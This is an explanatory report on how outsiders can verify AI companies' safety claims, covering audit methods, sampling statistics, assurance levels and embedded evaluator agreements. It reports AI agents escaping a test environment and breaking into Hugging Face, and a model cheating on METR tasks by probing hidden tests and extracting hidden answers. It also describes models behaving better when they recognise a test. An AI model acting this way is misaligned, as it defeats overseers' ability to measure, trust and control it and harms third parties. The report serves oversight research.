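# Third-party verification of AI safety claims between parties that do not trust each other

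## Why outsiders cannot simply check an AI company's safety claims

Third-party verification of AI safety claims means that someone outside an AI company checks what the company says about the safety of its models and about its own conduct. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train and run the most advanced AI models, test them before release, largely in-house, and publish some of the results in a document called a system card. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, observed that consumers, businesses and governments have to take the companies' word for these tests.

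Verification involves three roles. A developer trains and runs a model and makes a claim about it. A verifier, who is neither the developer nor the user of the claim, checks it and reports. A relying party acts on the report, such as an insurer deciding whether to cover a firm that runs on AI, a government buying a model, or a rival developer wondering whether it can be careful without falling behind. One organisation can change roles. OpenAI and Anthropic have assessed each other's systems (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, *Frontier AI Auditing*, 2026), so each has been both developer and verifier.

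In AI, the question in this form dates to April 2020, when *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) was published. This long report, written by dozens of people from companies, universities and think tanks, noted that more than 80 AI organisations had published ethical principles, but outsiders had little means of telling whether any of them kept to theirs. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* compared this with air travel, where passengers rely on the laws, institutions and technology behind a manufacturer's safety claims rather than on its publicity. AI companies had made public assurances without comparable backing.

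"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" (2020) proposes verifiable claims as a remedy, defining them as falsifiable statements whose likely truth can be assessed with evidence and argument. "The cloud services on which our systems run are secure" roughly meets this definition. The paper's list of typical claims also includes "We will act in a way that aligns with society's interests", but it is hard to see what evidence could refute that.

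Honest developers also benefit when outsiders can check safety claims. Testing and safeguards cost money, and a careless company can make the same claims without paying for either. If buyers cannot tell the two companies apart, the careful one gets no credit for what it spent.

### Four kinds of claim

A developer may make a claim about a model's capabilities, such as that it gives an untrained person no useful help in making a pathogen. SecureBio, a nonprofit that measures what models can do in biology, tested OpenAI's Astra model for capabilities of this kind before its public release.

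Other claims concern safeguards. A model that has learned a great deal of dangerous biology may still be fairly safe to sell if it reliably refuses to share it. The claim "The model refuses dangerous biology requests" can be true or false regardless of how much dangerous biology the model has learned.

Some safety claims concern the company's own conduct, including whether it followed its own rules. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026. He says the company assured the public that it ran its experimental tests under strict controls and constant oversight. In July, OpenAI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, another AI company, and Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed the signs. No court has tested his allegations, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), and OpenAI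 replies that it has made an extensive and transparent effort to understand the problem. Experiments on the finished model could not settle this dispute, because it depends on what staff knew and did, and the evidence for that is in logs, messages and memories.

Pledges are the hardest claims to check, because nobody can verify one on the day it is made. A verifier can only check whether the pledge is specific enough to break, and return later to see whether it was kept. Many pledges fail the first check. In its summary of the 2020 report, OpenAI wrote that it would be "looking to adopt several of these mechanisms in the future", without saying how many or when. In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. The programme that followed in November fell well short of that, according to several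 researchers in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI answered that no standards for such arrangements exist yet and that it expects to deepen them over time.

### Why publication is not enough

The obvious answer is to have developers publish everything and let the world check. This works less well than it sounds.

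Some of the evidence ought to stay secret. Publishing the full test behind the refusal claim would reveal a list of dangerous questions and the phrasings that got past the safeguard. Developers already withhold the details of how they think someone might use AI to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They also have trade secrets and other people's personal data to protect. Developers use some models only internally, so outsiders cannot test them.

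Outsiders cannot tell good reasons for secrecy from bad ones. Brundage and colleagues accepted in 2020 that developers' worries about disclosure are justified, but added that the same worries can become a motive for evading scrutiny. A redacted paragraph may hide technical details that should stay secret, or something that would embarrass the company. Legal force does not solve the problem either. Bonta complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had engaged constructively with his office and had published detailed technical and independent reports (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). A citizen who reads both statements cannot decide between them.

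Interpreting the evidence also takes skill and a lot of time. When three outside researchers investigated OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack, they had six days on site in total and so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. The researchers said the agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers", as Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports. A hospital's purchasing department, which lacks these specialists' expertise, would be unable to make sense of the same files.

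The developer also decides what to show. Outside evaluators usually work under private contracts, and the developer has a large say in when they test, what they test and what they publish. When SecureBio tested Astra, a case described in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), OpenAI had agreed to five business days, but SecureBio got four. AEF-1, a voluntary industry standard, says an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. Outsiders know how little time SecureBio had only because it filled in the standard's disclosure form, since a system card that only mentioned outside testing would have left this out.

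Publishing a safety claim is still useful because critics can try to refute it, which is easier than confirming it. Anyone with an account can refute "the model refuses dangerous biology requests" by getting a dangerous answer. But an account alone isn't enough to establish that the claim is true, which is usually what the relying party wants to know.

### Authenticity, completeness, validity

Suppose a developer reports that its new model refused 990 of 1,000 dangerous biology requests. An outsider would need to confirm three things before relying on that number.

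Evidence is authentic if it is what the developer says it is. For a test result, this means that the test took place and was run on the model that customers will use. The product combines a trained model with hidden instructions, filters that screen questions and answers, and rules that send different users to different models. A developer might test with a strict filter and sell the product with a looser one without intending to deceive anyone. If someone changes a filter's threshold in March, for example, the test result from January no longer describes the current product. Brundage and colleagues call this configuration drift in their 2026 paper. They suggest that auditors develop statistical signatures of a model to confirm that the one they examined is the one on sale.

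Evidence is complete if nothing that matters is missing. A report can mislead through incomplete evidence even if every number in it is accurate. The developer may have run a test five times and reported only the best result, or tested its flagship product but left out a less restricted version built for one large customer. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) argues that lasting access to one fixed version of a model helps, because outsiders can repeat the runs and the developer can no longer pick the flattering ones. This access helps only with models that the outsider knows about. To find the others, a verifier needs some inventory of what the company has built, or records of how it used its computing power, which would show a large unannounced training run.

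Completeness looks like the hardest of the three tests for an outsider to apply, because a missing document leaves nothing to examine, while a forged one may contain traces of the forgery.

Evidence is valid if it supports the claim. The 990 refusals may not support the developer's claim, even if they are genuine and nothing is missing. The claim was about dangerous requests in general, but the test covered only 1,000 of them, perhaps each put once and in plain words. Real misusers keep trying. If every attempt had an independent 1 per cent chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would have a chance of 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent, of getting at least one answer. Actual attempts are not independent, and a clever misuser learns from each refusal, so the true figure could be much higher. It could also be lower if the ten failures all came from one odd phrasing that the developer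 has since blocked.

Anthropic made a related point about the industry's tests, including its own, in a paper of 13 November. According to Kumari, in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not reveal how a model behaves in real situations, because a model can answer properly at first and then give way as the user gradually shifts the context. Refusals in a chat window also do not carry over to a model working as an agent, which uses tools and pursues a task through many steps, each of which may look innocent. Models also increasingly recognise tests, and may behave better in them than elsewhere. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, has written that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in situations where they believe no one is watching.

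A safety test can also be invalid because it overstates danger. A model that answers a forbidden question with confident nonsense fails the refusal test, even though its answer endangers nobody. An evaluator who has little time and cannot see the model's reasoning may count that answer as dangerous.

Safety engineers in aviation and nuclear power use a notation that separates a claim, the evidence for it, and the argument connecting the two. Authenticity and completeness are properties of the evidence, but validity is a property of the argument, so a seal or signature on a test result cannot establish it. The following sections assess each mechanism, from audits to sealed processors, for authenticity, completeness, and validity.

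### Evaluation, audit, certification, inspection

People use the words "evaluation", "audit", "certification" and "inspection" loosely, and a company that has had one of these done may be content to let the public think it has had another. An evaluation measures or characterises something about a model, a system or an organisation. For example, anyone who sends a model 1,000 biology requests and counts the refusals has done an evaluation. In an audit, a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's records, activities, technology and claims, then states a degree of assurance that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. A certification is an independent body's statement that a system has met criteria fixed beforehand. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications and information agency, adopts this definition in *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024).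 An inspection, in ordinary usage, is a visit to look at premises, equipment or records as they stand, often by an official with the legal power to enter.

For the refusal claim, an evaluator reports that the model refused 990 of the 1,000 requests. An auditor asks who chose the requests, whether there were other runs, and whether the product uses the same filter as the test. A certifier compares the result with a pass mark, but no agreed pass mark exists for most of what matters in AI. An inspector visits in person and asks to see the server.

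### What the relying party still has to trust

Verifying safety claims without mutual trust still requires some trust. In 2020, Brundage and colleagues used "trust" as a verb to mean gaining confidence in another party's claims because of evidence. An outsider can gain that confidence even if it thinks badly of the developer, but it has to trust the means by which the evidence reaches it.

The relying party may trust a verifier, but it then needs to believe that the verifier is competent, saw enough, and would have reported bad news. A procedure can partly replace that trust. If the rules of a test are public and several hostile parties can rerun it, no single tester's honesty matters much, though everyone still depends on the test being a sensible one. The relying party may also rely on a device, such as a processor that reports which program it ran, but it then has to trust whoever designed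 and built the processor.

Developers also have reason to distrust verifiers, because opening their systems risks leaks, and an evaluator who works for several companies can unintentionally carry know-how from one to the next. Charnock and colleagues think such leaks are unlikely and list precautions from other industries, such as temporary accounts, on-site reading rooms and confidentiality agreements. The problem is worse between rivals. Two developers might each be willing to slow down if they were sure the other would, but proving it would mean sharing the secrets they compete on, which could also break competition law. States negotiating over weapons have long faced a similar problem, because each suspects the other of cheating in secret and that suspicion gives it a reason to cheat too.

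The 2020 report sorted its ten proposed mechanisms into three families, which correspond only roughly to the verifier, the procedure and the device. The institutional family addresses people and their incentives through third-party audits, red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail), rewards for people who report flaws, and the sharing of information about incidents between companies. The software family produces evidence about particular systems through logs of how a system was built and run, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), and techniques that protect private data during training and use. The hardware family includes security features for AI chips, precise measurement of the computing power a project uses, and public funding for the computing power academics need to repeat a large company's experiments.

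The paper does not present any of these measures as sufficient by itself. According to the paper, some important claims cannot be verified, and public authorities still have to align developers' incentives with the public interest. Third-party auditing is first on its list. Given the difficulties with publication, the advantage of auditing is that an auditor can read in private what a developer cannot safely publish.

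## How an audit makes a claim usable by people who distrust the company

Investors buy shares in companies whose managers they have never met and have no particular reason to believe. They can do so partly because an outside auditor has examined the accounts under rules published in advance. Proposals to audit AI developers borrow this arrangement and much of its vocabulary, but only some parts of a financial audit apply to AI.

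### A financial audit, step by step

*AS 1105*, a standard on audit evidence, sorts the assertions that managers make in financial statements into five categories. It was written by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets the standards for audits of American listed companies. If a maker of hospital beds reports that customers owe it $40 million, its managers are asserting that the debts exist, that the list of them is complete, and that they are worth $40 million even after allowing for customers who will not pay. They are also asserting that the company still owns the debts and has not sold them to a bank, for example, and that the accounts describe them properly. Evidence for one assertion may be useless for another. A signed order helps to show that a debt exists, but not that the customer can pay it.

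The managers and the auditor also work from the same accounting standard, which determines, for instance, whether beds that left the factory on 31 December count as this year's sales. When the auditor calls the accounts fair, the auditor means that they conform to this standard, so even a reader who trusts nobody involved knows what the auditor is vouching for.

Auditors look only for errors that matter. The PCAOB's *AS 2105* takes its test for these from the US Supreme Court: a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would have thought it significantly changed the overall picture. The auditor has to turn this test into a sum of money to plan the work. For the bed maker, the sum might be $2 million for the accounts as a whole. It would be lower for customer debts, perhaps $1 million, because errors too small to matter individually can add up.

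The auditor then gathers evidence, preferably from people the company does not control. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2310*, the auditor chooses which customers to ask and corresponds with them directly. A company that picked the customers could pick friendly ones, and one that handled the letters could forge the replies. A form on which the customer fills in the amount may give better evidence than one that asks the customer to confirm a printed figure. A reply from a different address from the one the auditor used is a warning sign. Asking the company's own staff is not enough by itself.

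Confirmation works less well for checking completeness. The PCAOB's sampling standard, *AS 2315*, points out that letters about the debts on a company's list cannot reveal a debt missing from the list. To find unrecorded sales, an auditor starts from the shipping documents, where those sales would have left a trace, and checks whether the accounts include them.

An AI auditor has fewer outsiders who can confirm a company's records than a financial auditor does. The closest equivalent to a shipping document is a record of computing power. If a developer rents its chips, the supplier could confirm how much it used, but a developer that owns its data centres may have nobody outside the company to ask. No outsider is likely to know which hidden instructions a product was running under on a particular date in the past.

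A financial audit ends in an opinion. Under the PCAOB's *AS 1000*, the auditor aims for reasonable assurance that the accounts are free of material misstatement, whether from error or fraud. A parallel American standard, *AU-C Section 200.06* (2019), describes this as "a high, but not absolute, level of assurance", but much of the public takes the opinion as a guarantee. Brundage and colleagues, whose proposal for AI audits borrows heavily from finance, warn that this "expectations gap" has persisted in financial auditing despite reforms.

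### The audit risk model

Auditors have a simple model for deciding how much testing is enough:

AR = IR × CR × DR

Audit risk (AR) is the risk that the auditor approves accounts that are materially wrong. Inherent risk (IR) is how prone a figure is to material error before anyone checks it. Control risk (CR) is the risk that the company's own checks fail to prevent or catch such an error in time. Detection risk (DR) is the risk that the auditor's tests also miss it.

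Suppose the auditor of the bed maker will accept an audit risk of 5 per cent. Customer debts are easy to get wrong, so she puts inherent risk at 0.8. The company's checks would catch about half of the material errors, so control risk is 0.5. Detection risk can then be at most 0.05 ÷ (0.8 × 0.5) = 12.5 per cent, which means her tests must catch at least seven in eight of the material errors that the company's checks miss. If she decides that those checks are worthless, control risk rises to 1 and her tests can miss at most 6.25 per cent of material errors.

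The PCAOB splits detection risk further, into the risk that broad checks (such as comparing the total with last year's sales) miss an error and the risk that tests of individual items miss it too. If the bed maker's auditor thinks the broad checks would miss half of all material errors, her item tests may miss a quarter of those, which keeps detection risk at 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125. The PCAOB presents the multiplication as a planning aid and cautions that it leaves factors out. *AS 1101*, the PCAOB standard that defines audit risk, includes no multiplication, only the rule that detection risk must fall as the risk of misstatement rises.

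Multiplying the three risks also assumes that they are independent, which is reasonable for honest mistakes but not for fraud. A dishonest manager can inflate the sales, tell staff to skip the check and prepare the documents the auditor will see. All three risks then rise together, and the true audit risk may be far above 5 per cent. The same would apply to an AI developer hiding a training run.

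AI auditors have a more basic problem with the first two terms. An accountant who puts inherent risk at 0.8 is drawing on long experience of customer debts going bad, while nobody has comparable experience of safety claims about models that are a few months old. A cautious AI auditor would set both terms to 1, so only the tests could reduce the audit risk.

### What 300 clean tests prove

Auditors usually test a sample. Suppose an auditor draws 300 requests at random from all those that users sent to a model last month, and finds that the model handled every one properly. If the model had mishandled 1 per cent of the month's requests, the chance of drawing 300 good ones would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 per cent. At any higher failure rate, the chance would be smaller. The auditor can therefore state with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate was below about 1 per cent.

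Financial auditors reason in the same way. In an example from the PCAOB, an auditor who will tolerate a 5 per cent rate of lapses in some routine check examines 60 items and finds no lapses. This is good enough, because a company with a true rate of 5 per cent would have no lapses in the sample only about 4.6 per cent of the time (0.95⁶⁰). Two lapses would be too many, because the same company would have two or fewer about 42 per cent of the time. The total number of items barely matters, so an auditor learns about as much from 300 random draws out of ten million requests as from 300 out of ten thousand.

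The number of tests an auditor needs depends on how rare a failure they must rule out. As a rule of thumb, if n tests find no failures, the failure rate is likely below 3/n, so ruling out a rate of one in a million takes about three million clean tests. A rate of 1 per cent may be tolerable for missing signatures on invoices, but in a product that gets a million requests for help with weapons, it would mean 10,000 dangerous answers.

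The conclusion also holds only for cases like the ones in the sample. Every item must have had a chance of being drawn. An auditor may learn a lot from items picked by hand, but PCAOB rules forbid projecting the result onto the rest. Safety testers usually write or choose their questions, since nobody has a list of all the dangerous requests people might make. If a model refuses 300 of the testers' questions, the 1 per cent figure applies only to the kinds of questions testers think of.

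Accountants are also strict about evidence that a company cannot produce. If an auditor selects a record to test the company's controls and cannot examine it, she should ordinarily count it as a lapse. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to do something similar and assume the worst when a developer refuses access without good reason.

Even when the sampling is sound, the inference is weaker for AI because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it does with customers, whereas an invoice doesn't change when an auditor examines it. Financial auditors face the same problem when they watch people work, so they treat what they see as limited evidence. Suppose that 270 of the 300 requests looked like a test to the model and only 30 passed for real use. Thirty clean results would show only that the failure rate in real use is below about 10 per cent, a limit ten times higher than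 the one the auditor believes she has established. She also has no reliable way of knowing which requests passed for real use, or whether any did.

The other difficulty is that random sampling estimates the average failure rate, while a user looking for weak points needs only one phrasing that works. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to one phrasing in 10,000. A random sample of 300 phrasings would miss the weak one about 97 per cent of the time. The average failure rate would be tiny, but once somebody finds that phrasing and posts it online, everyone who copies it gets the dangerous answer.

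Penetration testing, a practice from computer security, is a better model for this. Hired experts try to break into a client's systems and combine small weaknesses into large ones. Brundage and colleagues want this kind of adversarial testing at the core of AI audits for misuse and security. It does not produce a failure rate. If the experts find nothing, the client has learned that these people, with this much time and access, found nothing, which is still useful.

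### Auditing the company as well as the model

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described what an audit of a leading AI developer would involve. They define frontier AI auditing as third parties rigorously checking developers' safety and security claims and evaluating their systems and practices against relevant standards. Both require deep but secure access to non-public information. "Frontier" covers general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best, and the paper focuses on those whose developers do not release the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

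The audit would cover four groups of risks: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft or tampering, and harms that arise between people and systems, such as emotional dependence. The paper leaves out slower changes to society, such as people losing skills they hand over to AI.

Its most useful idea is the "abstraction error", in which an auditor is right about the part she examined but wrong about the company because she took that part for the whole. If she tested only refusals in a chat window, for example, she knows little about how the same model behaves as an agent. She can also overestimate the risk if she examines only the model, since good controls can keep a worrying model fairly harmless. An auditor can make the same error about security. A company may guard its public product well but its research servers badly, and a thief who copies the weights can run the model without any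 of the filters she tested. At least two leading AI companies have had research secrets stolen.

Auditors should look at the whole company: its models and systems, its computing hardware and how it uses that hardware, and its governance, such as who can approve a release and whether staff cut corners. Knowing about governance also helps auditors decide how far to believe everything else, since a risk assessment is less credible if its author's bonus depended on the launch.

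The audit's findings would be valid only for a limited time. Auditors would review governance once or twice a year, since it changes slowly, and would conduct a new review after a new release or a serious incident. Automated monitoring would track the product's behaviour. The conclusion would lapse if an important assumption stopped being true.

Auditors need standards to audit against. The paper lists company policies, regulations and industry best practice as sources, and acknowledges that audits require meaningful standards with strong incentives to comply. Company policies are a weak source by themselves, because a sceptic learns little from an audit showing that a developer followed its own policy unless the policy was demanding.

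### Four levels of assurance

The paper's four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) specify what readers must take on trust to accept an audit's conclusion. The costs below are rough estimates that Brundage and colleagues consider very uncertain.

| Level | Time and cost | What the reader must assume | What the audit can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | What the company tells the auditor is largely true | Undeclared systems; documents that differ from practice; any deliberate concealment |
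| AAL-2, moderate | Months; about $1 million or more | The areas sampled are typical, and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Hidden training runs; long-running concealment; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Compromised monitoring or chips; collusion between several parties |
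| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Well-studied cryptography is sound, and nobody has a wholly new way to cheat | Evasion that well-funded designers of the checks did not foresee |

At AAL-1 the auditor runs her own tests on one system but accepts most of the company's statements without checking them. At AAL-2 she repeats a sample of the company's tests, interviews staff in several departments and checks that the model she examined is the one on sale, which is enough to expose sloppiness and cherry-picked results. An AAL-3 auditor may look into anything, and reviews major training runs and releases as they happen. AAL-4 borrows from arms control, with unannounced inspections, rewards for whistleblowers and the destruction of sample chips to look for tampering. It is intended for uses such as checking an agreement between the United States and China.

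Reasonable assurance in a financial audit covers fraud as well as error, whereas the two lower AALs are designed mainly to catch mistakes. The SEC's *The Auditor's Responsibility for Fraud Detection* warns auditors against concentrating on error and overlooking signs of fraud. Financial auditors do miss frauds, including enormous ones, but they are supposed to look for them. An AAL-2 report might suit an insurer who thinks a developer is honest but careless. A rival who suspects the developer of lying needs at least AAL-3, because relying on a lower level would mean assuming the developer is honest. A very suspicious rival with a lot at stake would not accept AAL-3 either.

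AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not feasible when the paper appeared. The authors thought AAL-2 would be ready by mid-2026, and that AAL-3 and AAL-4 might follow in early and late 2027 if serious investment began soon. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

They judged that frontier AI auditing, as they define it, did not yet exist at the end of 2025, though a few recent assessments reached AAL-1. Most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users. Some system cards mentioned outside evaluators without naming them. Assessments were one-off, and few covered governance or safety culture.

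The industry describes outside checks more narrowly. The Frontier Model Forum's members are AI developers, and its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) gives outsiders three jobs. They can confirm the developer's work by repeating its tests or by asking whether those tests measure the right thing. A test of what a model knows about pathogens, for example, may not show whether the model can help someone make one. Outsiders can also test the same claim with their own methods. The third job is to supply expertise and extra staff, which is hardly verification. The Forum itself describes this job as less about evaluating safety claims than about designing specialised tests or adding capacity.

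The Forum explicitly excludes wider auditing practices and regulatory compliance. In its account, the developer engages assessors where it thinks this is appropriate, and decides when they work and how deeply they look. Under the January 2026 proposal, the auditor can choose her methods and widen her inquiry when something looks wrong. This freedom matters to a relying party who distrusts the developer, because a developer that sets the questions can avoid awkward ones without falsifying anything. The Forum's narrower approach does have a practical justification. It points out that few organisations can do this work well and that, without technical standards, assessors design their studies differently and get results that are hard to compare.

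### One model, three results

An evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how serious this lack of standards can be. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, tested the finished model and a version without its usual guardrails, and could read the model's raw reasoning. OpenAI also answered a questionnaire. This is roughly the access that Brundage and colleagues list for AAL-1. (They count an earlier METR review, of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models, among the first AAL-1 audits. Three of the paper's co-authors work at METR.)

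METR wanted to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of software task it completes in half of its attempts. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to do it. But METR caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model added code to its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests were. In another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

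METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gives a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. If cheating counts as success, the figure is more than 270 hours. Excluding attempts with cheating gives 71 hours, but leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the interval runs from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

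The gap between 11 and 270 hours comes from the choice to count cheating as failure or success, so a larger sample would not close it. Someone who wants to use the model to write software should count cheating as failure, because the work was not done as asked, but someone who worries about what the model could achieve by any means might reasonably count it as success. Without an agreed rule, a developer can quote the low figure to a regulator and the high one to investors, and both will be accurate. Accounting standards exist to prevent this sort of thing, so a bed maker can't define "sale" differently for each audience.

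METR still reached a conclusion. It did not believe that the model would make fully automated AI research possible, or that it met the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this on the long-term trend in AI and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied. METR thus relied on the company's figures where the independent measurement had failed, and used a threshold that the company had written.

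Some of the evidence could also be read either way. METR found it reassuring that the model's misconduct was so easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse things too. But METR said it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to hide it, and METR had observed this model reasoning about its test environment. An auditor could hardly set a pass mark for misconduct, because a low count might mean that a model is better behaved or better at hiding misconduct. METR thinks that telling these apart takes deep access to the developer's internal systems. The contract for its own access allowed OpenAI to block some conclusions, and METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

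Supporters of early audits can reply that accounting standards also grew out of practice, and that nobody would have written good ones without audits to learn from. The history of auditing rules supports them. According to the Federal Register (2024), the American profession's association first developed the general principles that *AS 1000* has now replaced, including reasonable assurance and independence. The PCAOB adopted them in 2003 as a stopgap. Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB modernizes audit standard for confirmation* traces the previous rules on writing to customers to a text from the same association that took effect in 1992. METR makes a related case for its own work, which it sees as a way to try out the mechanics of outside evaluation before formal oversight adds friction.

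This is a fair reply, but those rules cover how to check. AI developers and their auditors also lack rules about what to report. Accountants had an advantage because they could count in money before anyone standardised the accounts. AI measures also become outdated. The 270-hour figure is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks, so any standard built on those tasks would soon need harder ones. How to score cheating is a simpler question, and evaluators could agree on it without waiting for a regulator. Until they do, publishing all three figures with the rule behind each, as METR did, at least lets an insurer see which one a developer is quoting.

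## What evaluators inside AI companies may see and publish

In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company, on rather different terms.

### What a test of the finished model misses

Evaluators have usually tested a model shortly before its release. METR argued in January 2025, in one of its *Updates*, that this is inadequate because a model can be dangerous before the public gets it. By the time of a pre-release test, the company may have been using the model for months. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training three models between July and October 2026 that it had not released by early November. An unreleased model could sabotage an experiment or attack another company before any pre-release test began. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face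 in July did so from a test environment, with no customer involved.

Evaluators also learn little from a finished model about how it came to behave as it does. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for safety risks, has agreed to examine four claims at OpenAI. The claims, quoted in thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, all concern subversion, meaning that a model covertly works against its developer's intentions. They are that training did not encourage subversion, that hard tests do not bring it out, that no model has attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

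An evaluator who has only the finished model can test the second claim and little else. She needs the training data and a record of which behaviour was rewarded to check the first, since a model that learned to deceive its testers may pass every test of the finished model. She needs logs of what models did inside the company to check the third claim, and access to the systems meant to monitor those models to check the fourth.

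### Three levels of access

In a January 2026 paper on external evaluation, Charnock and colleagues divide access into three parts: what the evaluator can do with the model, what the developer tells her about it, and how much time she has. They propose three access levels (ALs). At AL1, the evaluator has "black-box" access, meaning she sends the model questions and reads the answers, as a customer would, and the developer gives her minimal information. At AL2, she has "grey-box" access, with a partial view of the model's workings, and receives substantial information. At AL3, she has "white-box" access to the model's internals, including its weights, and receives comprehensive information.

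The main benefit of more access is fewer false negatives, which are tests that miss a real danger. Suppose a model refuses every question about pathogens. An AL1 evaluator cannot easily tell whether the model is unable to answer or only refusing to. An evaluator who can also test a version without the usual guardrails is much more likely to find out.

These levels are different from the AALs, which grade how much a reader must assume before accepting an audit's conclusion. Charnock and colleagues designed the AL levels for tests of dangerous capabilities. An AL3 evaluator could have all of a model's weights and still not know what the model did on the company's servers last month, or whether anyone there noticed. Finding this out requires logs, internal messages and conversations with staff, which is why evaluators are put inside the company.

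### What the companies promised and what they signed

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. The first step of his plan was to embed independent evaluators in AI companies, and Anthropic pledged to give them employee-level access. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI.

The companies then had to negotiate what this meant. Reuters reported in October that both had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic later became more open in them (NDTV, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*). OpenAI had meanwhile published four areas that it wanted assessors to test and seven principles for them to follow, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety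 assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). One principle was that the company should have time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay is sensible for a security hole, which criminals could otherwise use, but it makes less sense for a finding that the company broke its own rules, since waiting cannot undo that.

Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October. OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, the nonprofit research lab Transluce and the interpretability specialist Goodfire on 16 November. The table compares the terms. The Anthropic terms come from NDTV, Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* and UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The OpenAI terms come from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*,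 Boise State Public Radio, and Apollo's terms as thezvi quotes them.

| Term | Anthropic with METR (October) | OpenAI with its four assessors (November) |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six METR employees | Six people from Apollo; OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team |
| Duration | In place since October | Apollo: four months. Transluce: six weeks from early December |
| Systems | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams can use, except customer data, legally privileged material and, as a rule, model architecture | Apollo: selected models, copies saved during training, training data, monitoring records. Transluce: a handful of models, selected internal tests, transcripts. METR: alignment and monitoring in the largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire: models during training |
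| Access to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with a colleague | Apollo may talk to approved staff, and must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with anyone else |
| Scope | METR assesses risks, incidents and practices; Anthropic defines the closed areas | A separate agreement with each assessor; OpenAI decides on Transluce's requests for more access |
| Redaction rights | Anthropic can require cuts in narrow categories fixed beforehand, but cannot veto findings | OpenAI may request cuts of confidential information; Transluce may not publish results on internal-only models |
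| Right to disclose redactions | METR may challenge cuts publicly without revealing their content | Apollo and Transluce may say how cuts affected their conclusions |
| Disputes | METR can make its objection public | Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives, then to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |

(Reinforcement learning is training in which a model tries things and is rewarded for what works.)

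METR's position at Anthropic comes fairly close to the September pledge. The largest exception is model architecture, which Anthropic withholds because evaluators may also work for other companies. According to Clubic, Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details when the stakes justify it, after an internal review.

Anthropic is setting up three tiers of evaluators. Only METR is in the third and highest tier, and the others get much less access. Second-tier evaluators receive more information than first-tier ones and can publish without approval, subject to cuts that they can challenge in public. First-tier evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, is in the first tier. Readers who see that an evaluator "works with Anthropic"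 therefore need to know its tier, because Anthropic may have chosen to release a favourable first-tier report from among several.

OpenAI's agreements fall short of Altman's promise, and Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. In October, METR had proposed that evaluators doing independent experiments should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment at OpenAI would be "less expansive" than the one METR had proposed.

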